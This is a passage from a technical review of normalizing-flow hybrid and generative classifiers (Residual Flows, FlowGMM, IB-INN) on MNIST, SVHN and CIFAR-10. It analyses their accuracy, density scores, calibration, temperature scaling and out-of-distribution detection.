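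The rejection rule also did less well than on MNIST. The histograms of log p(x) show a clear separation between house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs, and at λ = 1/D the averages differ by about 11,500 bits per image. Yet the entropy on CIFAR-10 is only 1.677. Rejecting every photograph would give about 2.24, the entropy of the class frequencies in SVHN's training set, where ones are much more common than nines. If the rule worked as it did on MNIST, at least a quarter of the photographs must have passed the threshold, and more if the classifier was uncertain about any of them. By the same reasoning, nearly half or more passed at λ = 0.1/D and at least 4% at 10/D. The threshold is probably too low because a single strange house number among the 73,257 training images can lower the minimum density. A threshold set to exclude, for example, the lowest 1% of training images might have rejected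 many more photographs.

The CIFAR-10 label loss is consistent with this. At λ = 0.1/D it is 5.06, worse than the plain classifier's 4.60, so the images that got through still received confident answers.

Nalisnick and colleagues also plotted accuracy against confidence for a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar images, a test Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had used. For each confidence level, they discarded all predictions below it and measured the accuracy of the rest. The rejection rule helps almost automatically, because a rejected SVHN input gets a top probability of only 0.19, the frequency of the digit 1, and is discarded at any higher confidence level.

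For classification, the paper tests OOD detection on only two pairs, MNIST against NotMNIST and SVHN against CIFAR-10, and gives no AUROC for either. It warns that the rule "is not guaranteed to work in all settings", because deep generative models can give unfamiliar inputs a higher likelihood than familiar ones, as happens when a model is trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN. Nalisnick and colleagues regard this as a problem for every deep hybrid model.

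They also trained a DIGLM to predict flight delays from eight attributes, using 5 million flights for training and 100,000 flights from a slightly different distribution for testing. The test flights had visibly lower densities, which is some evidence that the density can reflect a mild shift in the data when there are few dimensions.

### Learning from unlabelled images

A density model can also learn from images without labels, because log p(x) doesn't depend on them. With 1,000 labelled digits, the MNIST error was 6.61%. When Nalisnick and colleagues added the remaining training images without their labels, it fell to 0.99%, close to the 0.73% of a model trained with all the labels. On SVHN, the same step lowered the error from 19.26% to 5.90%.

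The results can't be attributed entirely to the density term. The training also rewarded confident predictions on unlabelled images and used virtual adversarial training, which looks for the small change to an image that most alters the prediction and trains the classifier to resist it. Both techniques work without a density model, and the paper doesn't report results with the density term alone.

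### Replacing the coupling layers

The λ = 0 flow may have been less accurate than an ordinary network partly because its coupling layers leave half of their input unchanged. Chen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Residual Flows for Invertible Generative Modeling*, instead started from the residual block, y = x + g(x), which most strong image classifiers of the time used. Such a block is invertible if g is a contraction, meaning that g always brings two points closer together. To invert it, one guesses x and repeatedly replaces the guess with y − g(x). For example, if g(x) = 0.5x and y = 3, a first guess of 3 is followed by 1.5, 2.25, 1.875 and so on, approaching the correct answer, 2.

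The Jacobian of a residual block isn't triangular, so the determinant is harder to get. The log-determinant equals an infinite series in the Jacobian J of g:

log det(I + J) = tr(J) − tr(J²)/2 + tr(J³)/3 − …

In the example, J is 0.5, and the first four terms give 0.5 − 0.125 + 0.042 − 0.016 = 0.401, close to the exact ln 1.5 = 0.405. An earlier design, the invertible residual network, stopped the series after a fixed number of terms. During training, large networks improved their estimated scores by increasing the resulting error. On CIFAR-10, one such network's estimated score fell below 0.8 bits per dimension while its true score fluctuated above 3.66.

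Chen and colleagues removed the bias by making the stopping point random. They always compute the first two terms and then a random number of further ones, dividing each further term by the probability of reaching it, so that a term computed half the time counts double. They compute four terms on average. The result is correct on average but noisy for a single image, so for evaluation they compute 20 terms before the random part, which makes the noise negligible. Trained on density alone, Residual Flow scored 3.28 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, against 3.35 for Glow.

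The hybrid version has small classification branches at several depths of the flow. Each branch applies a convolution and averages over the image, and a linear softmax layer takes the outputs of all the branches together. The averaging can discard information because the branches are not part of the invertible path. The classifier can therefore use intermediate features, whereas the DIGLM uses only the final latent code.

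*Invertible DenseNets with Concatenated LipSwish* (Perugachi-Diaz, Tomczak and Bhulai, 2021) keeps this hybrid design but changes g. In i-DenseNet, each layer inside g passes on its input alongside its transformed output, as in the DenseNet classifier. Joining the two parts could stretch distances by up to √2, so i-DenseNet rescales the result to keep g a contraction. The model has about as many parameters as Residual Flow (24.9 million against 25.2 million) but is slower to train.

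The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for hybrids built from each kind of block. The first two rows are coupling flows that Chen and colleagues trained for comparison, and the second uses Glow's learned mixing of channels.

| Block | Accuracy, λ = 0 | Accuracy, λ = 1/D | Bits per dimension, λ = 1/D | Accuracy, λ = 1 | Bits per dimension, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupling | 89.77% | 87.58% | 4.30 | 67.62% | 3.54 |
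| Coupling with mixing | 90.82% | 87.96% | 4.09 | 67.38% | 3.47 |
| Residual Flow | 91.78% | 90.47% | 3.62 | 70.32% | 3.39 |
| i-DenseNet | 92.40% | 90.79% | 3.49 | 75.67% | 3.31 |

Better blocks improve the results in every column. The coupling flows degrade most at λ = 1/D, where they lose two to three points of accuracy and still model the density poorly. Chen and colleagues conclude that coupling blocks are flexible enough to do either task well, but not both at once.

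Joint training hurt classification and density estimation in both newer designs. At λ = 1/D, Residual Flow was 1.3 points less accurate than its λ = 0 version, and its density was 0.34 bits per dimension worse than the density-only model's, or about 1,040 bits per image. The i-DenseNet lost 1.6 points of accuracy, and its density was 0.24 bits per dimension worse than the 3.25 it reached when trained on density alone. Its samples at this weight looked noisy, with a lot of red and brown. At λ = 1, density was only 0.11 bits per dimension worse for Residual Flow and 0.06 for i-DenseNet, but accuracy fell sharply.

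Some of the density gap has other causes. The density-only Residual Flow had four extra blocks at the end and different pixel preprocessing. Perugachi-Diaz and colleagues also trained it for 1,000 passes through the data, compared with 400 for the hybrids. The density of the hybrid at λ = 1/D was still improving when training stopped. That hybrid's accuracy had levelled off after about 250 passes, so longer training would probably not have recovered the lost accuracy.

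How much accuracy falls also depends on the data. With residual blocks, it fell from 99.53% at λ = 0 to 98.69% at λ = 1 on MNIST, but from 96.72% to 58.52% on SVHN. Digits on a plain background showed little of the conflict, as Fetaya and colleagues also found. None of these hybrid experiments tried a weight between 1/D and 1, which differ by a factor of 3,072 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, so the best compromise may lie between them.

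Neither follow-up paper tested its hybrids on OOD inputs or measured calibration, although Chen and colleagues name OOD detection as a reason to build them. The papers therefore improved the architectures without adding evidence for the rejection rule.

Grathwohl and colleagues compared the flows with a different kind of hybrid. They treated the sum of a classifier's exponentiated logits as an unnormalized density and trained an ordinary Wide-ResNet both to classify images and to model their density. It reached 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 95.8% for the standard classifier. They listed Residual Flow at 70.3%, its result at λ = 1. That choice is defensible because their own model also gave the two terms equal weight, but at λ = 1/D Residual Flow trails their model by 2.4 points rather than 22.6. Their model has no bits-per-dimension score because its normalizing constant can't be computed,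 and its training regularly diverged and had to be restarted.

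## A flow with one Gaussian per class and its overconfident probabilities

FlowGMM, by Izmailov and colleagues, is a Real NVP flow with one latent Gaussian per class. It classifies by Bayes' rule, so training doesn't have to balance a separate classifier's loss against the density. Before training, they draw each class mean at random from a standard Gaussian and set every class covariance to the identity matrix. They keep these Gaussians fixed and train only the flow, by maximum likelihood, to send each image close to its class mean. When the classes are equally common, the predicted class is the one with the nearest mean.

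Trained with all the labels, FlowGMM classified 99.63% of MNIST, 95.81% of SVHN and 88.44% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Its accuracy was 89.3% in the paper's calibration experiment, which used 9,000 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. An ordinary softmax network makes less than half as many errors, but FlowGMM's CIFAR-10 accuracy is good for a flow trained with full weight on the density. The maximum-likelihood flow of Fetaya and colleagues reached 56.8%, and the coupling hybrids of Chen and colleagues about 67% at λ = 1.

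The fixed means probably explain much of this difference, though the networks also differ in other ways. If the class Gaussians can overlap, a flow that learns nothing about the labels loses only 2.3 nats per image. FlowGMM's Gaussians can't move, so a flow that ignored the labels would do best by sending all ten classes to the region around the average of the ten means. The squared distance from there to a class mean is about 0.9D, so each image would lose about 0.45D nats compared with a flow that sent it to its own class's mean. On CIFAR-10 that is about 1,400 nats, or 0.65 bits per dimension, so maximum likelihood training strongly favors separating the classes. Izmailov and colleagues report no bits per dimension, so how much this forced separation worsens the density estimates is unknown.

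Izmailov and colleagues designed FlowGMM mainly for semi-supervised learning. On CIFAR-10, it reached 78.24% accuracy with 4,000 labelled and 46,000 unlabelled images, against 73.13% with the labelled images alone. In *Semi-Conditional Normalizing Flows for Semi-Supervised Learning*, Atanov, Volokhova and colleagues (2019) measured an error of 14.2% on MNIST with 100 labels for a flow with one Gaussian per class. The error was 1.9% when they replaced the Gaussians with a small flow that takes the label as input.

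### Distances between random means

The random means make the class probabilities extreme, and the reason is the number of dimensions. Take a latent code s from the Gaussian of class 1, so that s = μ₁ + ε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise. The squared distance from s to its own mean is the squared length of ε, which averages 1 per dimension, or D in total. The difference between s and another class mean is ε + μ₁ − μ₂. This is a combination of three independent standard Gaussians, so its squared length averages 3D. The log-density under a class is a constant minus half the squared distance to its mean, and the average log-odds of class 1 over class 2 are therefore

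½ (3D − D) = D

This is 784 nats on MNIST and 3,072 nats on CIFAR-10, where the wrong class would get a probability of about 10⁻¹³³⁴. The paper's appendix omits the ½ and gets 2D, which leads to the same conclusion. On CIFAR-10, the log-odds for a given pair of means vary between codes with a standard deviation of only about 78 nats. The boundary between two classes lies about 39 standard deviations from either mean, so almost no image would be ambiguous if codes followed this mixture.

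Real codes don't follow the mixture that closely, since the flow misclassified about one CIFAR-10 test image in nine. Izmailov and colleagues found that the predicted probabilities were nevertheless all close to 0 or 1. The measured ECE of 10.8% is consistent with this, because a classifier that was always 100% confident would have an ECE equal to its error rate, which was 10.7%. The negative log-likelihood of the labels was 2.98 nats, worse than the 2.30 of a uniform guess, even though the classifier was right 89.3% of the time. If the errors account for nearly all of the loss, each one added about 28 nats, and the correct class typically got a probability of about one in a trillion. A deficit of 28 nats is tiny beside 3,072, so the misclassified images lay fairly near a boundary by the standards of the mixture.

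The same arithmetic also casts doubt on Izmailov and colleagues' claim that the boundary between classes lies in a region of low density. Their evidence is the poor images that the flow generates halfway between two MNIST digits of different classes. But the midpoint between two typical codes from different classes has an average squared distance of D to each of the two means, half from the gap between the means and half from the averaged noise. Its latent density is therefore about as high as that of the two codes. Hardly any codes should fall there, but a threshold on the latent density wouldn't reject one that did. The log-determinant could still lower the density of the corresponding image, but the geometry fits what Fetaya and colleagues saw when they blended CIFAR-10 photographs.

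### One variance fitted on held-out images

Izmailov and colleagues corrected the probabilities after training by changing a single number. They replaced the identity covariance of every class with σ²I and chose the σ² that minimized the negative log-likelihood of the labels on validation images. The log-density of a code under class k is then

−‖z − μₖ‖² / (2σ²) − (D/2) log(2πσ²)

The last term is the same for every class, so it cancels in Bayes' rule. The class probabilities are then a softmax over the original scores, −½‖z − μₖ‖², each divided by σ².

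This is exactly temperature scaling, the method that Guo and colleagues recommended for softmax networks. It divides all logits by one positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax, and here T = σ². (Theisen and colleagues write the shared covariance as τ²I and call τ the temperature, so their temperature is the square root of T.) A larger T makes the probabilities more even. In the example with z = ln x, raising σ² from 1 to 2 lowers the log-odds of class A at x = 1 from 2 to 1 and its probability from 0.88 to 0.73. The order of the classes stays the same, so the accuracy doesn't change.

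The table shows the effect, with label loss in nats. The MNIST model was trained on only 1,000 digits because a model trained on the full set makes too few mistakes for a useful calibration test.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Label loss before | Label loss after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.3% | 0.295 | 0.094 | 0.024 | 0.004 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% | 2.98 | 0.444 | 0.108 | 0.038 |

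Izmailov and colleagues conclude that distances in latent space are related to the true class probabilities, and a comparison with a fixed-confidence rule supports them. If the rule gave FlowGMM's predicted class a probability equal to the model's accuracy, 89.3% on CIFAR-10, and divided the rest equally among the other nine classes, its label loss would be about 0.58, clearly worse than the recalibrated model's 0.444. On MNIST the same rule would score about 0.18, against 0.094. The distances therefore help to tell easy images from hard ones, which was not apparent from the original probabilities of nearly 0 and 1.

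*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves several properties of this fit. The loss is convex in 1/T, so a simple search finds the best temperature. At that temperature, the average loss on the true labels equals the average entropy of the predictions. The average entropy of the corrected FlowGMM on CIFAR-10 should therefore be about 0.44 nats, compared with almost zero before. Temperature scaling is also the only linear rescaling of the logits that never changes the predicted class. But if the classifier makes no mistakes on the validation images, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, so the fit makes the classifier even more confident. FlowGMM trained on all of MNIST would make only about four mistakes on 1,000 validation digits, so the fitted temperature would depend heavily on a few images.

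The fitted variance suits the class posterior but not the density. A code that follows the original mixture has a squared distance of about D to its mean, so a variance of 1 fits it best. If the fitted σ² were 10, the log-density of a typical CIFAR-10 image would fall by about 2,150 nats, or one bit per dimension. It therefore makes sense to use σ² for the class probabilities and keep the original variance for p(x). Learning the class means along with the flow, as Ardizzone and colleagues later did, removes the random spacing that made the correction necessary.

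### The same correction on softmax networks

Before temperature scaling, FlowGMM was less well calibrated than the softmax networks of its time, and it gained less from the scaling. Guo and colleagues measured ECE before and after scaling with 15 bins and 5,000 validation images, compared with 1,000 validation images for FlowGMM. All the rows below are for CIFAR-10.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after |
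|---|---|---|
| FlowGMM | 10.8% | 3.8% |
| ResNet, 110 layers | 4.6% | 0.83% |
| Wide ResNet, 32 layers | 4.52% | 0.54% |
| DenseNet, 40 layers | 3.28% | 0.33% |
| LeNet, 5 layers | 3.02% | 0.93% |

After the correction, FlowGMM's ECE was about the same as that of the softmax networks before correction. The smaller validation set is unlikely to explain much of the difference, because the fit has only one parameter. Guo and colleagues also tried separate scales and offsets for each class and found nearly the same scale for all of them. A single scale therefore corrected most of the softmax networks' miscalibration, but evidently a smaller share of FlowGMM's.

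The 2017 finding that softmax networks are overconfident is out of date. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested newer image classifiers on ImageNet and found that they tend to be underconfident. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with 86.2% accuracy, was underconfident with an ECE of 0.094, close to the 0.108 of the overconfident FlowGMM. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016.

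More elaborate corrections have also improved. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *CalArena*, compared 19 methods on 20 sets of predictions from vision models. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE by 8.58 percentage points on average, almost as much as the best method, structured matrix scaling, which lowered it by 8.87 points. Structured matrix scaling adjusts each class score using the scores of all classes. Temperature scaling ranked only eighth on the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities. Berta and colleagues prefer to rank methods by this score because it also penalizes corrections that make the predictions less informative. Temperature scaling did better on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, ranking third on both measures.

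A temperature fitted on one kind of image can also fail on another. Hekler and colleagues fitted it on ordinary ImageNet photographs and applied it to photographs corrupted by, for example, blur or fog. At the highest severity, temperature scaling raised the ECE of the EVA network by 0.034. Izmailov and colleagues tested their fitted variance only on images from the same dataset, so FlowGMM's improvement may not hold when the data changes either.

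### Confidence far from the data

Even a perfectly fitted temperature leaves the probabilities unreliable far from the training data. When all classes share a covariance matrix Σ, such as the identity, the posterior is a softmax over scores that are linear in z, because the only quadratic term in the log-densities, −½ zᵀΣ⁻¹z, is the same for every class and cancels. The scores are wₖ·z + bₖ, with wₖ = Σ⁻¹μₖ and bₖ = log πₖ − ½ μₖᵀΣ⁻¹μₖ.

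Now start from any code z₀ and move a distance t in a direction v. The log-odds of class k over class j become

(wₖ − wⱼ)·z₀ + bₖ − bⱼ + t (wₖ − wⱼ)·v

which is a straight line in t. If class k has the largest value of wₖ·v, its log-odds over every other class rise without limit, and its posterior probability approaches 1. Every direction has such a class unless two or more tie for the largest value. With Σ = I, the latent density under every class meanwhile shrinks roughly like exp(−t²/2). The posterior becomes more certain as the code moves into regions where the model expects no data at all.

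On CIFAR-10, a code can move any distance in at least 3,063 of the 3,072 latent dimensions without changing the class probabilities, because the ten class means have at most nine independent differences and the remaining dimensions are at right angles to all of them. The code's density still falls as fast as it would in any other direction.

In the one-number example, p(A|x) approaches 1 as z moves further below A's mean, while the density falls. The log-odds of class A over class B are 2 − 2z. At z = −6, or x ≈ 0.0025, they are 14, so p(A|x) exceeds 0.999999. The latent density under A is only about 6 × 10⁻⁹ there, because the code is six standard deviations from A's mean. The density in x is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, roughly 180,000 times lower than at x = 1. A fitted variance of 4 would reduce p(A|x) at z = −6 to 97%, but the probability would exceed 0.999999 again by z = −27. Temperature scaling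 only changes how far out a code must be to reach a given confidence.

With random class means in D = 3,072 dimensions, a code doesn't have to move far to get an overconfident probability. A code drawn from a standard Gaussian centred on the origin belongs to none of the ten classes. Its squared distance to every class mean is about 2D, but chance differences between these distances still favour one class. With σ² = 1, the code's log-likelihood under the nearest class is on average about 36 nats higher than under the second nearest, so the classifier would give the nearest class a probability of almost exactly 1.

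Giving each class its own variance doesn't fix the overconfidence. Far from the data, the class with the widest Gaussian is the most probable in every direction, and its log-odds grow with the square of the distance. Ordinary softmax classifiers have the same weakness, since their last layer is also linear in its features. A flow also outputs the input's density, which could reveal that the input is unusual.

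### Fashion images and digits

Izmailov and colleagues tested whether a mixture of Gaussians is less prone than a single Gaussian to giving unfamiliar images a high likelihood. They used small greyscale images of digits (MNIST), letters (NotMNIST) and clothing (FashionMNIST).

FlowGMM trained on the digits gave the letters and the clothing lower likelihoods than the digits, as hoped. But when it was trained on the clothing, it gave the digits higher likelihoods than the clothing. It assigned about 75% of the digits to the Gaussian for sandals, the class with the largest share of empty pixels, and many of them had higher likelihoods under that Gaussian than real sandals did. The model trained on digits made a similar mistake with a completely black image, giving it a very high likelihood and assigning it to the digit 1, which leaves more of the image empty than any other digit.

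Izmailov and colleagues show these results as histograms and give no AUROC, so they don't say how often a threshold would fail. But for the clothing model, a rule that rejects low-likelihood images would accept most of the digits. The classifier would label most of those as sandals, probably with near certainty unless the researchers had fitted the variance.

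## A flow trained with the information bottleneck on CIFAR-10

FlowGMM fixed its class means at random points to keep the classes apart, which made its probabilities extreme. The information bottleneck invertible neural network (IB-INN) of Ardizzone and colleagues (NeurIPS 2020) instead learns the means and separates the classes through its loss. It is a generative classifier with one unit-variance Gaussian per class. Its loss comes from information theory, and adjusting a single weight in it takes the model anywhere from a pure density model to a pure classifier.

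### The bottleneck and the invertible network

The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed in 2000, is a criterion for choosing features Z of an input X that will help to predict a label Y. Written as a loss, it is

L = I(X, Z) − β I(Y, Z)

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other, which is zero if the two are independent. Features can carry at most 2.30 nats about ten equally common classes but thousands about an image. Minimizing the loss favours features that contain information about the label and little else about the image, and β sets the weight on label information.

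A flow can't discard any information about an image, because its latent code determines the image exactly. Specifying a continuous variable exactly takes an infinite amount of information. For example, suppose x is a single number drawn from a standard Gaussian and observed with Gaussian noise. The observation carries 2.31 nats about x if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, 4.61 nats at 0.01 and 6.91 nats at 0.001. Each tenfold cut in the noise adds 2.30 nats, so the total has no upper limit. A flow's code is a noiseless copy of the image, so the mutual information I(X, Z) between image and code is infinite and the information bottleneck loss is undefined.

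Ardizzone and colleagues make the mutual information between an image and its code finite by adding Gaussian noise ε with a small standard deviation σ to every pixel. The code z = f(x + ε) then no longer determines the clean image x exactly.

Noise alone doesn't give the network anything to learn, however. An invertible map preserves mutual information, so the noisy code carries exactly as much information about the clean image as the noisy image does. One of the reviewers of the paper by Ardizzone and colleagues pointed out that this amount depends on the data and on σ but not on the network. The same holds for the information about the label. Ardizzone and colleagues therefore replace both terms with what they call mutual cross-information, CI. It averages over real data, as mutual information does, but computes the log-ratio inside the average from the model's densities q:

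CI(U, V) = E[log q(u, v) − log q(u) − log q(v)]

If the model is exactly right, CI equals I. If it is wrong, CI for the image is too high by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution of noisy images and the model's. CI for the label is too low by the average divergence between the true class posterior and the predicted one. Because the true mutual informations are constants, the loss reduces to

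loss = divergence of the image density + β × divergence of the class posterior + constant

The name "bottleneck" is therefore a little misleading. Training a softmax classifier with the same criterion removes irrelevant detail from the code, but training the flow does not. Ardizzone and colleagues note that their flow keeps orders of magnitude more information about the image than such classifiers do, since it needs that information to compute a density. In practice the objective trades off density modeling against classification.

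### Deriving the two losses

The image term splits into two averages:

CI(X, Z) = E[−log q(z)] + E[log q(z|x)]

The model supplies q(z) directly, as the mixture of class Gaussians Σₖ πₖ N(z; μₖ). To get q(z|x), Ardizzone and colleagues use the fact that a smooth function is almost linear over a very short distance, so f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + J(x)ε. For a known clean image, the noisy code is then a Gaussian centred on f(x) with covariance σ²JJᵀ. The average log-density of a Gaussian has a simple formula, which gives

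E[log q(z|x)] = −log |det J| − D log σ − (D/2) log(2πe)

Only the log-determinant depends on the network. Dropping the constants leaves the image loss:

L_X = E[−log q(f(x + ε)) − log |det J|]

This is the change-of-variables formula with its sign reversed, so L_X is the ordinary negative log-likelihood of a noisy image under a flow whose latent distribution is a mixture of Gaussians. It does not depend on the label, because the mixture sums over all the classes. The infinity was in the dropped term −D log σ, which is about 21,200 nats for a CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.001 and grows without limit as σ shrinks.

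The label term needs no approximation. CI(Y, Z) is the entropy of the labels, which is fixed, plus the average log-posterior of the true class:

L_Y = E[log (π_y N(z; μ_y) / Σₖ πₖ N(z; μₖ))]

The fraction is Bayes' rule for a generative classifier with a shared flow, so −L_Y is the usual cross-entropy loss, except that squared distances to the class means replace a softmax network's logits. The full loss is L_X − β L_Y.

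### Why β = 1 leaves the classes together

L_X contains −log q(z), and −L_Y contains +log q(z), from the denominator of Bayes' rule. At β = 1 the two cancel, and what remains is

−log N(z; μ_y) − log |det J| − log π_y

Apart from the constant log π_y, this is the class-conditional negative log-likelihood, the plain maximum-likelihood loss with which Fetaya and colleagues reached only 56.8% accuracy. The example flow z = ln x, with class means 0 and 2, confirms the cancellation. At x = 1 with true class A, the image loss −ln p(x) = 1.485 and the label loss −ln p(A|x) = 0.127 add up to 1.612. The class-conditional loss of 0.919 plus −ln 0.5 = 0.693 for the class prior gives the same total.

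Ardizzone and colleagues explain the weakness of this case in terms of attraction and repulsion. Let m be the average of the class means, weighted by the model's current posterior for the code z. To reduce the Gaussian part of the loss, a training step moves z in the direction

(μ_y − z) + (β − 1)(μ_y − m)

The first bracket attracts the code to the mean of its own class. The second repels it from the classes that the model confuses with the correct one, and is zero when the model gives the correct class probability 1. At β = 1 the repulsion is zero for every code. If the two class means are 0 and 2, the code is at 1, and the true class has mean 0, then each class has posterior probability 1/2 and m = 1. The total pull towards the correct mean then has strength 1 at β = 1 and 3,072 at β = 3,072.

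The class means respond in the same way. At β = 1 each mean moves only towards the codes of its own class, so the Gaussian terms don't push the means of overlapping classes apart. Ardizzone and colleagues say that the means then tend to collapse together and the flow effectively models the images without their labels. The plain loss doesn't require this collapse, because it still contains the log-posterior at weight 1, and a flow that separated the classes would score up to 2.3 nats better. But that gain is too small to have much effect beside the thousands of nats in the image term, as Fetaya and colleagues had argued.

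### The rescaled weight γ

A useful β is therefore in the thousands, and the right value depends on the size of the image. Ardizzone and colleagues divide L_X by the number of dimensions D and define γ = β/D. They also scale the whole loss so that it keeps roughly the same magnitude at every setting:

loss = 2/(1 + γ) × (L_X/D − γ L_Y)

This let them change β over five orders of magnitude without retuning anything else. On CIFAR-10, γ = 1 means β = 3,072, and plain maximum likelihood (β = 1) corresponds to γ ≈ 0.0003. To test the noise, they trained 25 models at γ = 0.2 with σ between 0.0001 and 1. Results did not depend on σ below about a quarter of the step between neighbouring pixel values. They then fixed σ at 0.001.

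The weight γ also connects the IB-INN to earlier flow classifiers. The hybrid model of Nalisnick and colleagues at λ = 1/D gives the density and the label the same relative weight as γ = 1. The reweighted loss of Fetaya and colleagues, −log p(x|y)/D − log p(y|x), is even closer. Since −log p(x|y) equals −log p(x) − log p(y|x) plus a constant, it is the IB-INN loss with γ = 1 + 1/D, or 1.0003 on CIFAR-10. Deriving the loss from information theory therefore gives almost exactly what Fetaya and colleagues chose by rebalancing. Their flow reached 83.2% accuracy and 3.54 bits per dimension, while the IB-INN at γ = 1 reached 89.7% and 5.25. The networks and the training procedure must account for nearly all of the difference.

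### The models in the comparison

The IB-INN network resembles a ResNet. It has 58 affine coupling blocks at three resolutions, a fixed cosine transform in place of a ResNet's final average pooling, and two fully connected blocks. Ardizzone and colleagues trained it for 450 epochs with the usual ResNet settings.

They compared it with several models that have the same number of parameters and the same training procedure:

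- Two flows use the plain class-conditional loss. One learns its class means, and the other keeps them fixed on a sphere to force some separation.
- An invertible softmax network uses the same flow architecture but projects its output to class scores and trains only as a classifier.
- A ResNet replaces each coupling block with an ordinary residual block.
- A second ResNet trains with the variational information bottleneck, an earlier form of the criterion for softmax classifiers.

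All the models use label smoothing with a factor of 0.05, which moves a little of the target probability from the correct class to the others. The IB-INN needs it because, with hard labels, the loss always favors greater separation between classes, so the class means move apart until training becomes unstable.

The table gives the CIFAR-10 results. Maximum calibration error is the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin. Integrated calibration error is the average gap over the whole confidence range, regardless of how many predictions fall in each part.

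| Model | Error | Bits per dimension | ECE | Maximum calibration error | Integrated calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow, density only (γ = 0) | – | 4.80 | – | – | – |
| Flow, plain maximum likelihood | 61.75% | 4.81 | 4.17% | 30.58% | 15.70% |
| Flow, maximum likelihood, fixed means | 40.04% | 4.83 | 7.13% | 70.63% | 30.11% |
| IB-INN, γ = 1 | 10.27% | 5.25 | 0.54% | 3.25% | 1.13% |
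| IB-INN, label term only (γ → ∞) | 8.72% | 17.27 | 0.81% | 13.94% | 5.57% |
| Invertible softmax network | 9.22% | – | 0.79% | 16.68% | 5.54% |
| ResNet with variational bottleneck | 6.83% | – | 0.81% | 26.56% | 13.75% |
| ResNet | 6.51% | – | 0.76% | 29.29% | 10.92% |

### Accuracy and density

Changing the weight from β = 1 to γ = 1 cuts the error from 61.75% to 10.27% with the same network. The plain flow's density score is almost identical to that of a flow trained without labels, 4.81 against 4.80 bits per dimension, which is consistent with the plain flow making no use of the classes. Fixing the means helped much less here than in FlowGMM, which had an error of 11.56%. FlowGMM's random means lie about 78 standard deviations apart. If the sphere here was much smaller, the classes could still have overlapped.

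Ardizzone and colleagues put the loss from the compromise at γ = 1 at about 10% in both error and density, relative to the extremes. That is right for density, where 5.25 bits per dimension is 9% above 4.80, or about 1,400 bits per image. The error is 11% higher than the invertible softmax network's, 18% higher than that of the IB-INN with the label term alone, and 58% higher than the ResNet's. Most of the gap to the ResNet comes from the invertible architecture, which adds 2.7 percentage points on its own, so an invertible network can be a worse classifier than an ordinary one of the same size. Learning a density as well adds about one more point.

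At the same relative weight, the Residual Flow hybrid beat the IB-INN on both measures, with 90.47% accuracy and 3.62 bits per dimension against 89.73% and 5.25. The density scores may not be strictly comparable because the IB-INN's Gaussian pixel noise differs from the usual kind, but a gap this wide suggests that a flow designed to resemble a ResNet is a weak density model.

Later work suggests that a flow can sometimes gain class information without generating worse images. When Chen and colleagues matched the first two blocks of TARFlow to a pretrained vision network, accuracy after 400,000 steps rose from 37.43% to 61.63%, and FID, a distance between generated and real images for which lower is better, improved slightly from 12.91 to 12.73. Matching the last two blocks instead gave a better FID (11.93) but lower accuracy (55.21%). These tests did not measure likelihood, so the effect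 on density could differ.

### What the calibration figures measure

Ardizzone and colleagues conclude that the IB-INN's uncertainty estimates are far better than the softmax models'. The three calibration columns support this to very different degrees.

The IB-INN experiments bin the probabilities of all ten classes to compute ECE, while the FlowGMM experiments bin only each image's top probability. The 10,000 test images give 100,000 entries, and most of these are tiny probabilities for wrong classes, where only a small gap is possible. Suppose a classifier's top probability is 4 points too high and its other nine are 4 points too low in total. Its top-class ECE is 4%, but the average gap over all ten entries is only 0.8%. The ResNet's 0.76% and the IB-INN's 0.54% are therefore not evidence of nearly perfect calibration.

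They also compare the observed rate in each bin with the bin's centre instead of its average confidence. The lowest bin runs from 0 to 1%, so its centre is 0.5%, and even a classifier that was always certain and always right would have an ECE of about 0.5%. The difference between 0.54% and 0.76% is therefore weak evidence by itself.

The difference is clearer in the other two columns. The largest gap between predicted probability and observed rate in any bin is 3.25% for the IB-INN and 29.29% for the ResNet. The integrated error, which averages the gap over the confidence range, is 1.13% against 10.92%. Since the ResNet's ECE is low, its large gaps must be at middling probabilities, such as 40% or 60%, which it rarely gives. A single bin can be noisy if it holds few predictions, but the integrated error averages over many bins and is also about ten times lower for the IB-INN.

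About half of the improvement in integrated error seems to come from the invertible network, since the invertible softmax model scores 5.54%. Training the same architecture with the IB-INN loss lowers the error to 1.13%. The comparison leaves out temperature scaling, which removed most of the miscalibration in the softmax networks that Guo and colleagues tested. The table therefore doesn't show how much of the ResNet's disadvantage would remain after that one-parameter correction.

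Plain generative training gave worse calibration than softmax training on all three measures. Ardizzone and colleagues call this "against expectations", because people had expected generative classifiers to be less accurate but to give better probabilities. They suggest that these flows' predictions are too noisy and inaccurate for any benefit to show.

Inaccuracy alone can't explain the calibration error, because even a uniform guess is perfectly calibrated. The flow with fixed means also looks overconfident. It scored 7.13% on this version of ECE, and a classifier with the same 40.04% error that always gave its top class a probability of 1 would score about 7.5%. It seems to have had the same fault as FlowGMM before its variance correction. The flow with learned means was less extreme, scoring 4.17% when a classifier that was always certain would score about 11.9%. In both cases the label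 has too little weight in the loss to correct the posterior.

Between γ = 0.02 and γ = 50, lowering γ, the weight on the label, generally improved calibration but reduced accuracy. Plain maximum likelihood corresponds to γ ≈ 0.0003 and is poorly calibrated, so calibration must start to worsen somewhere between γ = 0.02 and γ ≈ 0.0003.

### Unfamiliar images

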